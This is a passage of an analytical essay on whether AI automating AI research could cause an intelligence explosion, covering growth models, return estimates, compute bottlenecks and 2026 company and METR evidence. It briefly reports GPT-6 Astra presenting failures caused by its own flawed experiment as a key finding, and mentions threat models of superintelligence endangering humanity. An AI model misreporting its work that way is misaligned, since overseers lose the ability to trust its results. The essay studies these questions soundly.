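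Evans and colleagues see something similar inside language models. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning often resembles a debate between people with different views. Evans and colleagues report that encouraging such debates made the models more accurate. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models began to reason this way more often. Evans and colleagues expect intelligence to grow "like a city", with the next leap coming from billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, which could copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results.

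This is a good objection to the picture of a lone machine, but Chalmers's premises don't require the machine to be alone. AI₁ could be a large team of agents that builds a better team. Yudkowsky deliberately writes about "agencies", a term that includes well-coordinated groups. Genewein and colleagues think groups of agents and recursive self-improvement could contribute to superintelligence together. The debates that Evans and colleagues describe also took place inside individual models, so they are weak evidence that progress requires many separate minds. More minds don't always do better, either. Yudkowsky cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who had planned their moves together online.

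The speed of an explosion depends more on the role of people in these groups. Agents that constantly needed human judgement would often have to wait for it, while a society of agents that could do without it might improve as rapidly as a single machine. Evans and colleagues expect people to stay involved and want institutions in which some AI systems check others, much as courts and auditors do now.

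### If the explosion is slow or incomplete

If AI became somewhat more intelligent than people and then stopped getting more intelligent, the step to AI++ would fail, but the machines could still be very fast and numerous. Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did in five years. He thinks the gap between that being and us might be more like the gap between a person and a dog than the gap between a person and a mouse.

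Even if the most capable models stopped improving, cheaper computing could still change a great deal. Genewein and colleagues expect the intellectual work that AI can already do to become a cheap commodity, as manufactured goods did after the Industrial Revolution. They call this "cognitive industrialization".

A temporary acceleration could also be dangerous. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI might produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and governments would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another about matters such as new weapons. Chan and colleagues point out that some defences would be harder to speed up than the threats. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. They also acknowledge that slow experiments and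 supply chains might keep even superhuman AI from speeding up technology much.

Slower growth would weaken the usual argument that superintelligence threatens human survival. Thorstad notes that it would give competitors time to catch up with the leading AI system and everyone else time to react. Anyone who expects a catastrophe without an intelligence explosion has to explain how AI systems with more ordinary advantages, such as money, political influence and skill at hacking, could permanently harm humanity as a whole.

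## Whether research returns and bottlenecks allow an explosion

Thorstad mainly worries that ideas get harder to find, and Chan and colleagues reply that an AI workforce could grow faster than the difficulty. Most current models of an intelligence explosion use an equation from the economics of growth to work out which effect is stronger.

### Jones's equation with AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

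dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is the efficiency of the software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is the basic productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, and β for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.6, doubling the staff makes progress only about 52% faster. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β is 0.4 and the staff stays the same size, each doubling of efficiency cuts this rate by about a quarter.

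Human researchers can therefore sustain a steady growth rate only if their numbers keep rising. When their numbers rise just fast enough to cancel the growing difficulty, A doubles λ/β times for every doubling of L. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

r can stay above 1 even when research has diminishing returns. By Thorstad's figures for Moore's law, research effort on chips doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That puts r at around 5, even though ideas got harder to find. The figure for labour alone would be lower, because this measure of effort includes spending on equipment. Chip research didn't explode, because better chips didn't bring a proportionate increase in chip researchers.

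If AI systems do all the research, by contrast, labour is compute times efficiency (C × A), and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, this is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p and the ratio λ/β are both above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but otherwise they generally differ. Ord uses r for the exponent, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio, so an r of 1.2 in Ord's paper can correspond to an r of 1.5 in theirs.

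Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the growth rate rises by about 15%, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ | β | Exponent p | Returns r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
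|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 13% shorter | 2.9 years |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 15% longer | 10.1 years |

The top two rows have the same r but different speeds, so r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly. In the bottom row, progress slows, but efficiency still rises about a thousandfold in ten years.

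This model covers growth in the number of AI workers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls it a "labour explosion" and treats it as a rough lower bound, because companies could also put research effort into making the systems more intelligent. But Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues extend the model to more capable systems by assuming that a gain in capability is worth a proportionate number of extra researchers, an assumption they admit is questionable.

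### Estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and compared the growth in that number with existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

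The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that the true value has a 90% chance of being in that range under the assumptions used. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, and both include values low enough for progress to fade.

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate once AI does all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, in line with recent progress in training efficiency, progress becomes ten times faster than today's after eight or nine doublings, or about 1.5 years. This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

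A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the data determine the ratio of λ to β more precisely than either value alone. But the estimate of 1.5 years depends on the separate values too. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is slightly higher than in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, yet the tenfold acceleration takes about two and a half years, which would still be extremely fast.

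The ratio could be wrong in either direction. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas from others. For example, language models depend on residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a network, which came largely from computer vision. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute. Some software improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If compute stopped growing, similar improvements might achieve less, so the historical figures may overstate r.

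Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring a company's resources directly. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training overall improved about threefold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, and got an r just below 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, and including it would raise r. With errors this large, the evidence doesn't establish that r is above 1, but it makes that quite plausible.

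Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined r with two other uncertain quantities, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of efficiency. They estimated a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year. They assumed that efficiency could still improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion. The 60% estimate therefore depends on their judgement about several quantities that nobody has measured.

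### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute. If a company had a million AI researchers but no more computers than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can replace compute, for example when researchers choose and design their experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress no matter how much of the other is available.

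The data cover 27 company-years at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, so changes in the companies' mix of the two should show how easily one replaces the other. In the simplest version of the analysis, σ was 2.58, which means that labour replaces compute easily.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training runs, so each experiment takes more computing power as models grow. They estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

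If labour can replace compute, an explosion depends on whether r is above 1, as in Jones's equation. If it can't, an explosion driven by software alone requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research goes on. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, partly because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

Their data are too weak to decide between the two. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute and experiments took the rest. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but Whitfill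 and Wu warn that their result for large experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much.

Ho and Whitfill considered a case between these two, in which compute and labour each have a fixed share of influence (σ equal to 1). If compute's share is two-thirds and only labour grows, the effective returns are a third of r, which reduces even their highest central estimate of r, 1.9, to about 0.6. This calculation is the most serious challenge to the view that software alone will produce an explosion, because it doesn't assume that compute is an absolute limit.

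A ceiling could still be high enough to matter. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, σ is about 0.83, slightly below 1, so bottlenecks still limit progress. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress at most about 30 times faster, or a year of progress every twelve days.

The main question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. More efficient software reduces the compute a given experiment needs, but that doesn't help if companies use the same gains to train larger or better models and the experiments have to grow to match. However, researchers already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and a large AI workforce might get better at this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much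 they discover, which would provide much better evidence than estimates covering 27 company-years.

### Data and feedback

Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Models can partly replace this data by learning from their own attempts, as they do in maths and coding. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change training code, run it and see whether the score improves. Data may therefore limit self-improvement less than it limits AI in medicine or management.

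Cunningham and colleagues make this point with a model that separates "narrow" capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which produces most economic value. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research, so an AI company could have runaway progress in optimising software while its systems remained mediocre at much ordinary work. Any acceleration would probably also show up in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

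Progress in one narrow area could spread to others. For example, a system that was good only at improving algorithms might find a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce.

Data could also weaken the loop itself. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in data. Some of those gains can't be repeated, since a company that has already removed the worst text from its training data gains little by filtering it again. AI might be able to keep producing other kinds of data, such as new practice tasks with automatic checks. If Millidge is right, the loop depends mainly on how well AI can make training material, and estimates based on algorithms may be of little use in judging that.

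### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and one of those weeks is work that AI can't speed up. If AI makes the other nine weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a gain of only about fivefold. If AI makes that work a hundred times faster, the gain is about ninefold, and it can't exceed tenfold because the remaining week still has to be done at the old speed.

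Bottlenecks can also arise within the software. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a model that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. Progress is rapid until the other algorithm accounts for nearly all of the computation, and then progress stalls. They call this a "growth spurt". Some parts of the software are also close to their limits. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no improvement can more than double its speed.

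These ceilings hold only if the same tasks remain impossible to automate. If the part that AI can't speed up shrinks from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the maximum gain rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as raising both efficiency, which gets more research out of each unit of compute, and capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In this model, efficiency alone can't remove the bottleneck of the remaining human tasks, because research needs all the tasks and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. Whether human labour remains a bottleneck therefore depends on the growth of capability.

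Nobody has good data on which tasks will be automated last. Choosing what to work on and judging whether a surprising result is real are obvious candidates. The last few tasks might be automated soon after the others or decades later, and the equations don't help predict which.

### Long training runs

Jones's equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Taken literally, it implies that an enormous workforce could make enormous progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come after others.

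Training is the most important delay. A run for a leading model can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes only about two weeks, so several doublings would have to happen during a single training run of that length. Unless runs get much shorter, the acceleration stops well before the ninth doubling.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that training runs could get shorter, because better algorithms have made training more efficient in the past. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train an equally capable model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Developers can also avoid some long runs by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Chan and colleagues don't know how far this can go.

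*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, which compares how strongly AI feeds back into research with how quickly research gets harder. When the feedback is stronger, its effects grow from one development cycle to the next. Once research is fast enough, the length of the cycle limits the acceleration, and the rising difficulty can later end it. On this view, long training runs wouldn't prevent an explosion from starting, but they could keep it much slower than in a model of continuous improvement.

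### Adding chips and the wider economy

Most of these limits apply when only software improves. If AI also improved chip design and manufacturing, compute would grow, allowing more experiments. If AI raised a company's revenue, the company could buy more compute even without better chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields of research in which progress in one makes research in others more productive, as when better software aids hardware research and better hardware aids software research. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none of them could do so alone.

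In a simplified model, Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of the loops together, and progress can accelerate explosively only if the total exceeds 1. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the economic loops had a combined strength of 0.4, the total would be 1.1, so an explosion could still occur even though the software loop couldn't sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* similarly finds that if companies learn from one another's improvements, the whole industry can accelerate even when no single company could do so by itself.

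In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't change this result as long as automation spreads fast enough. The infinity is a feature of the equations, but the result suggests that a small amount of automation in the rest of the economy could make up for a software loop slightly too weak to cause an explosion by itself.

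That help would arrive more slowly than software does, because factories and power stations take years to build and local opposition can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. The combined loop is therefore a better argument for rapid change over several years than for an explosion within months.

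### Naam's case and the best reply

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who predicted the solar power boom unusually early, accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he argues that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He sees no sign of runaway acceleration and thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. Keeping up the present pace also takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology.

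Naam illustrates the strength of the loop with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which came out earlier the same month. Their calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It goes round the loop in three steps:

1. Research effort and software efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so doubling research effort should roughly double efficiency.
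2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort again, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

There is almost no direct evidence for the third step. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, a little over half of what the loop needs.

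Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With those numbers, the same calculation gives a loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak, which is close to Naam's range. His scepticism is reasonable if the lower estimates of productivity are right.

The best reply is that an average over the past two years is weak evidence about the next model. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the gain per point is probably still rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues accept that the gains haven't reached the threshold yet, but think newer systems are likely approaching it.

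The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the figure were tenfold and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would be only about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. But the threshold could also be higher than calculated. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't keeping pace, the returns are lower than the calculation assumes, which raises the threshold.

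AI companies have much of the missing information, including how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Naam wants better data, and Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without revealing much. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such reports.

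## How much of AI research AI does in late 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic also let the evaluation organisation METR examine some of its internal data. AI agents now write most of Anthropic's code, and at OpenAI they run for more hours than the researchers work. It is much harder to tell how much faster the models are improving as a result.

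### Code and experiments at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its working software in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code. Infobae reported in October that a securities filing by Anthropic put the September share above 90%. Some of the rise since May could come from a change in what the company counts, because its leaders had already claimed 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

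These shares don't measure the code's quality. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. But another copy of Claude judged the work, and it may overlook the same mistakes as the copy that did it.

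Anthropic also gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible, and the code must still pass the original correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

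This is good evidence that the models have improved at this kind of work, since they all started from the same code. The figure of 52 depends on how inefficient that code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Companies have already tuned their real training code heavily, so there is less room to speed it up. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

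### Research with less supervision

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, a method that reached 70% would close half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, and they designed every experiment themselves.

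The agents worked for 800 hours in total, whereas two people working normal hours for a week would work about 80. The compute cost about $18,000, which is still cheap for a research result. More seriously, the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Agents can try hundreds of variations when a problem has a scoring rule, but most research questions don't have one.

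Anthropic tested research judgement more directly with records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model's next step was better than the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

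The 64% figure is less impressive than it sounds because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so some that looked sensible to the judge might have failed. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments.

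In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter, which seems unlikely because companies would normally hand over the easiest work first.

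### Agent hours at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day. The total includes agents running in parallel and agents that other agents launched. An hour counts the same whether the agent solves a problem or makes no progress, and replacing the agents with slower ones would raise the figure.

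In November OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23% to 46%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

Agents also needed help with longer tasks. According to OpenAI's September figures, humans intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An automatic classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear results, which could have made the agents look better or worse than they were.

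OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's own success rates suggest that researchers can't yet rely on agents to finish even half a day's work without checking on them.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' text output by type of research work. Writing code was the largest category in January, and by August the agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. One team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output. A decision about what to study takes far fewer words than the code that follows, so this small share doesn't prove that agents contribute little to planning. But OpenAI says that people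 still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

### More code, more hours and longer tasks

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The October filing puts the figure at more than 45 times for the third quarter. Engineers are unlikely to have become over five times as useful within a few months, so either the two figures count different things or lines of code have become a poor measure of work. Anthropic says that 8 times almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

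Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have had someone spend four years on this, so it didn't gain four years of progress.

In a July note, METR (2026) tried to estimate how much an increase in code output speeds up research. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI makes the rest of the job no faster, a standard economic formula implies that 8 times as much code makes the researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Every formula that METR tried gave a productivity gain of more than 2 times. But METR assumed that the new code was worth as much per line as the old. If it were worth half as much, the standard formula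 would give a gain of 2 times.

Surveys are another weak source. Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure was the median answer when the company polled 130 of its research staff about Mythos Preview in March 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not saying what the question was or how long people spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) objected to the sample size and framing of a survey in an earlier Anthropic report, and noted that people find it difficult to judge how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic accepts that the true figure in March was probably somewhat below four.

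A controlled trial could avoid this problem by timing people with and without AI. METR has run such trials with software developers, but explained in February that they no longer give a reliable answer (METR, 2026). More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If the people who refuse are the ones who benefit most, the trial underestimates the benefit. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR couldn't tell how long each task took.

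METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, has risen quickly. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. Anthropic estimates that it has recently doubled about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven months.

The latest time-horizon estimates are very imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they would take a person. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR could measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant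 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Even a precise time horizon wouldn't be enough to determine the pace of research. A model that can complete two-day tasks instead of one-day tasks might need much less supervision from a researcher, but it makes little difference to a project that is waiting for a training run to finish.

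### METR's assessment of the pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

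The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other explanation it offers is that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's own scores would be the better guide. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend once unreleased internal models are included.

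METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the reasons.

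Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that redactions had affected them. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

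The assessment is still the best published evidence on the pace of progress inside an AI company, because METR saw data that no other outsider has described. It also went against expectations. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR's conclusion depends largely on evidence that other researchers can't see, so it deserves less confidence than one they could test.

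Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must strengthen its safeguards, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document.

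METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment, explains that if a company's models improve twice as fast, its researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double. Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, doubling the pace of discovery with the same compute for experiments requires researchers to work four times as fast (2²).

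The size of the speed-up needed depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of these models' training compute have typically been too high.

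Kaplan's account makes it more believable that AI could speed up progress by improving software, since most of the progress has come from software. It also implies that researchers would need a smaller speed-up. The table applies the same simple model to a doubling of overall progress.

| Share of past progress from algorithms | Required speed-up in algorithmic progress | Required speed-up in researchers' work |
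|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times | About 6 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times | About 4.5 times |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI was speeding up AI research about 10 times by November. Cotra compares this to a researcher getting ten days for every day that passes outside, which is worth far more than nine extra colleagues. The speed-up has to be larger than at the start because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

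The estimate is very sensitive to METR's figures. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI accounts for 80% of the gain, and two-thirds of past progress came from algorithms, researchers would need to be only about 2.2 times as fast, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find. That is close to the 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's survey.

A tenfold speed-up would bring the feedback loop close to sustaining itself, based on a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They put the threshold at a speed-up of about 15% per point on the Epoch index, which compounds to tenfold over about 16 or 17 points. Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models score higher still, so a tenfold speed-up would probably average slightly less than 15% per point.

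Cotra also says that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and one year of faster progress is too little to show that the pace will keep rising. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company can't add compute as quickly as it can launch more agents.

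### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six leading models met the standard for an employee on any task. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the work over.

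The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. An unsupervised research system that made this mistake could spend weeks following up a false result.

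Epoch is a small organisation, and its work isn't the same as training AI models. It also removes tasks that models can do well enough, so the remaining tasks are ones AI still tends to fail. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task and now partly automates that step in its daily work. Progress has been quick, since the best average was 65% in October.

The November results also show a weakness in METR's main measure. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch index but differ by 17 points on Epoch's real work. If Anthropic's version of the index has a similar weakness, a doubling of progress on benchmarks might mean a smaller gain in research ability.

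Epoch's results are still compatible with a large speed-up for researchers. Hong and colleagues say that every output they tested would need revision or rejection, but an expert at an AI company can correct an agent's flawed draft and still save many hours. The mistakes would matter much more if nobody caught them.

### Work under human direction

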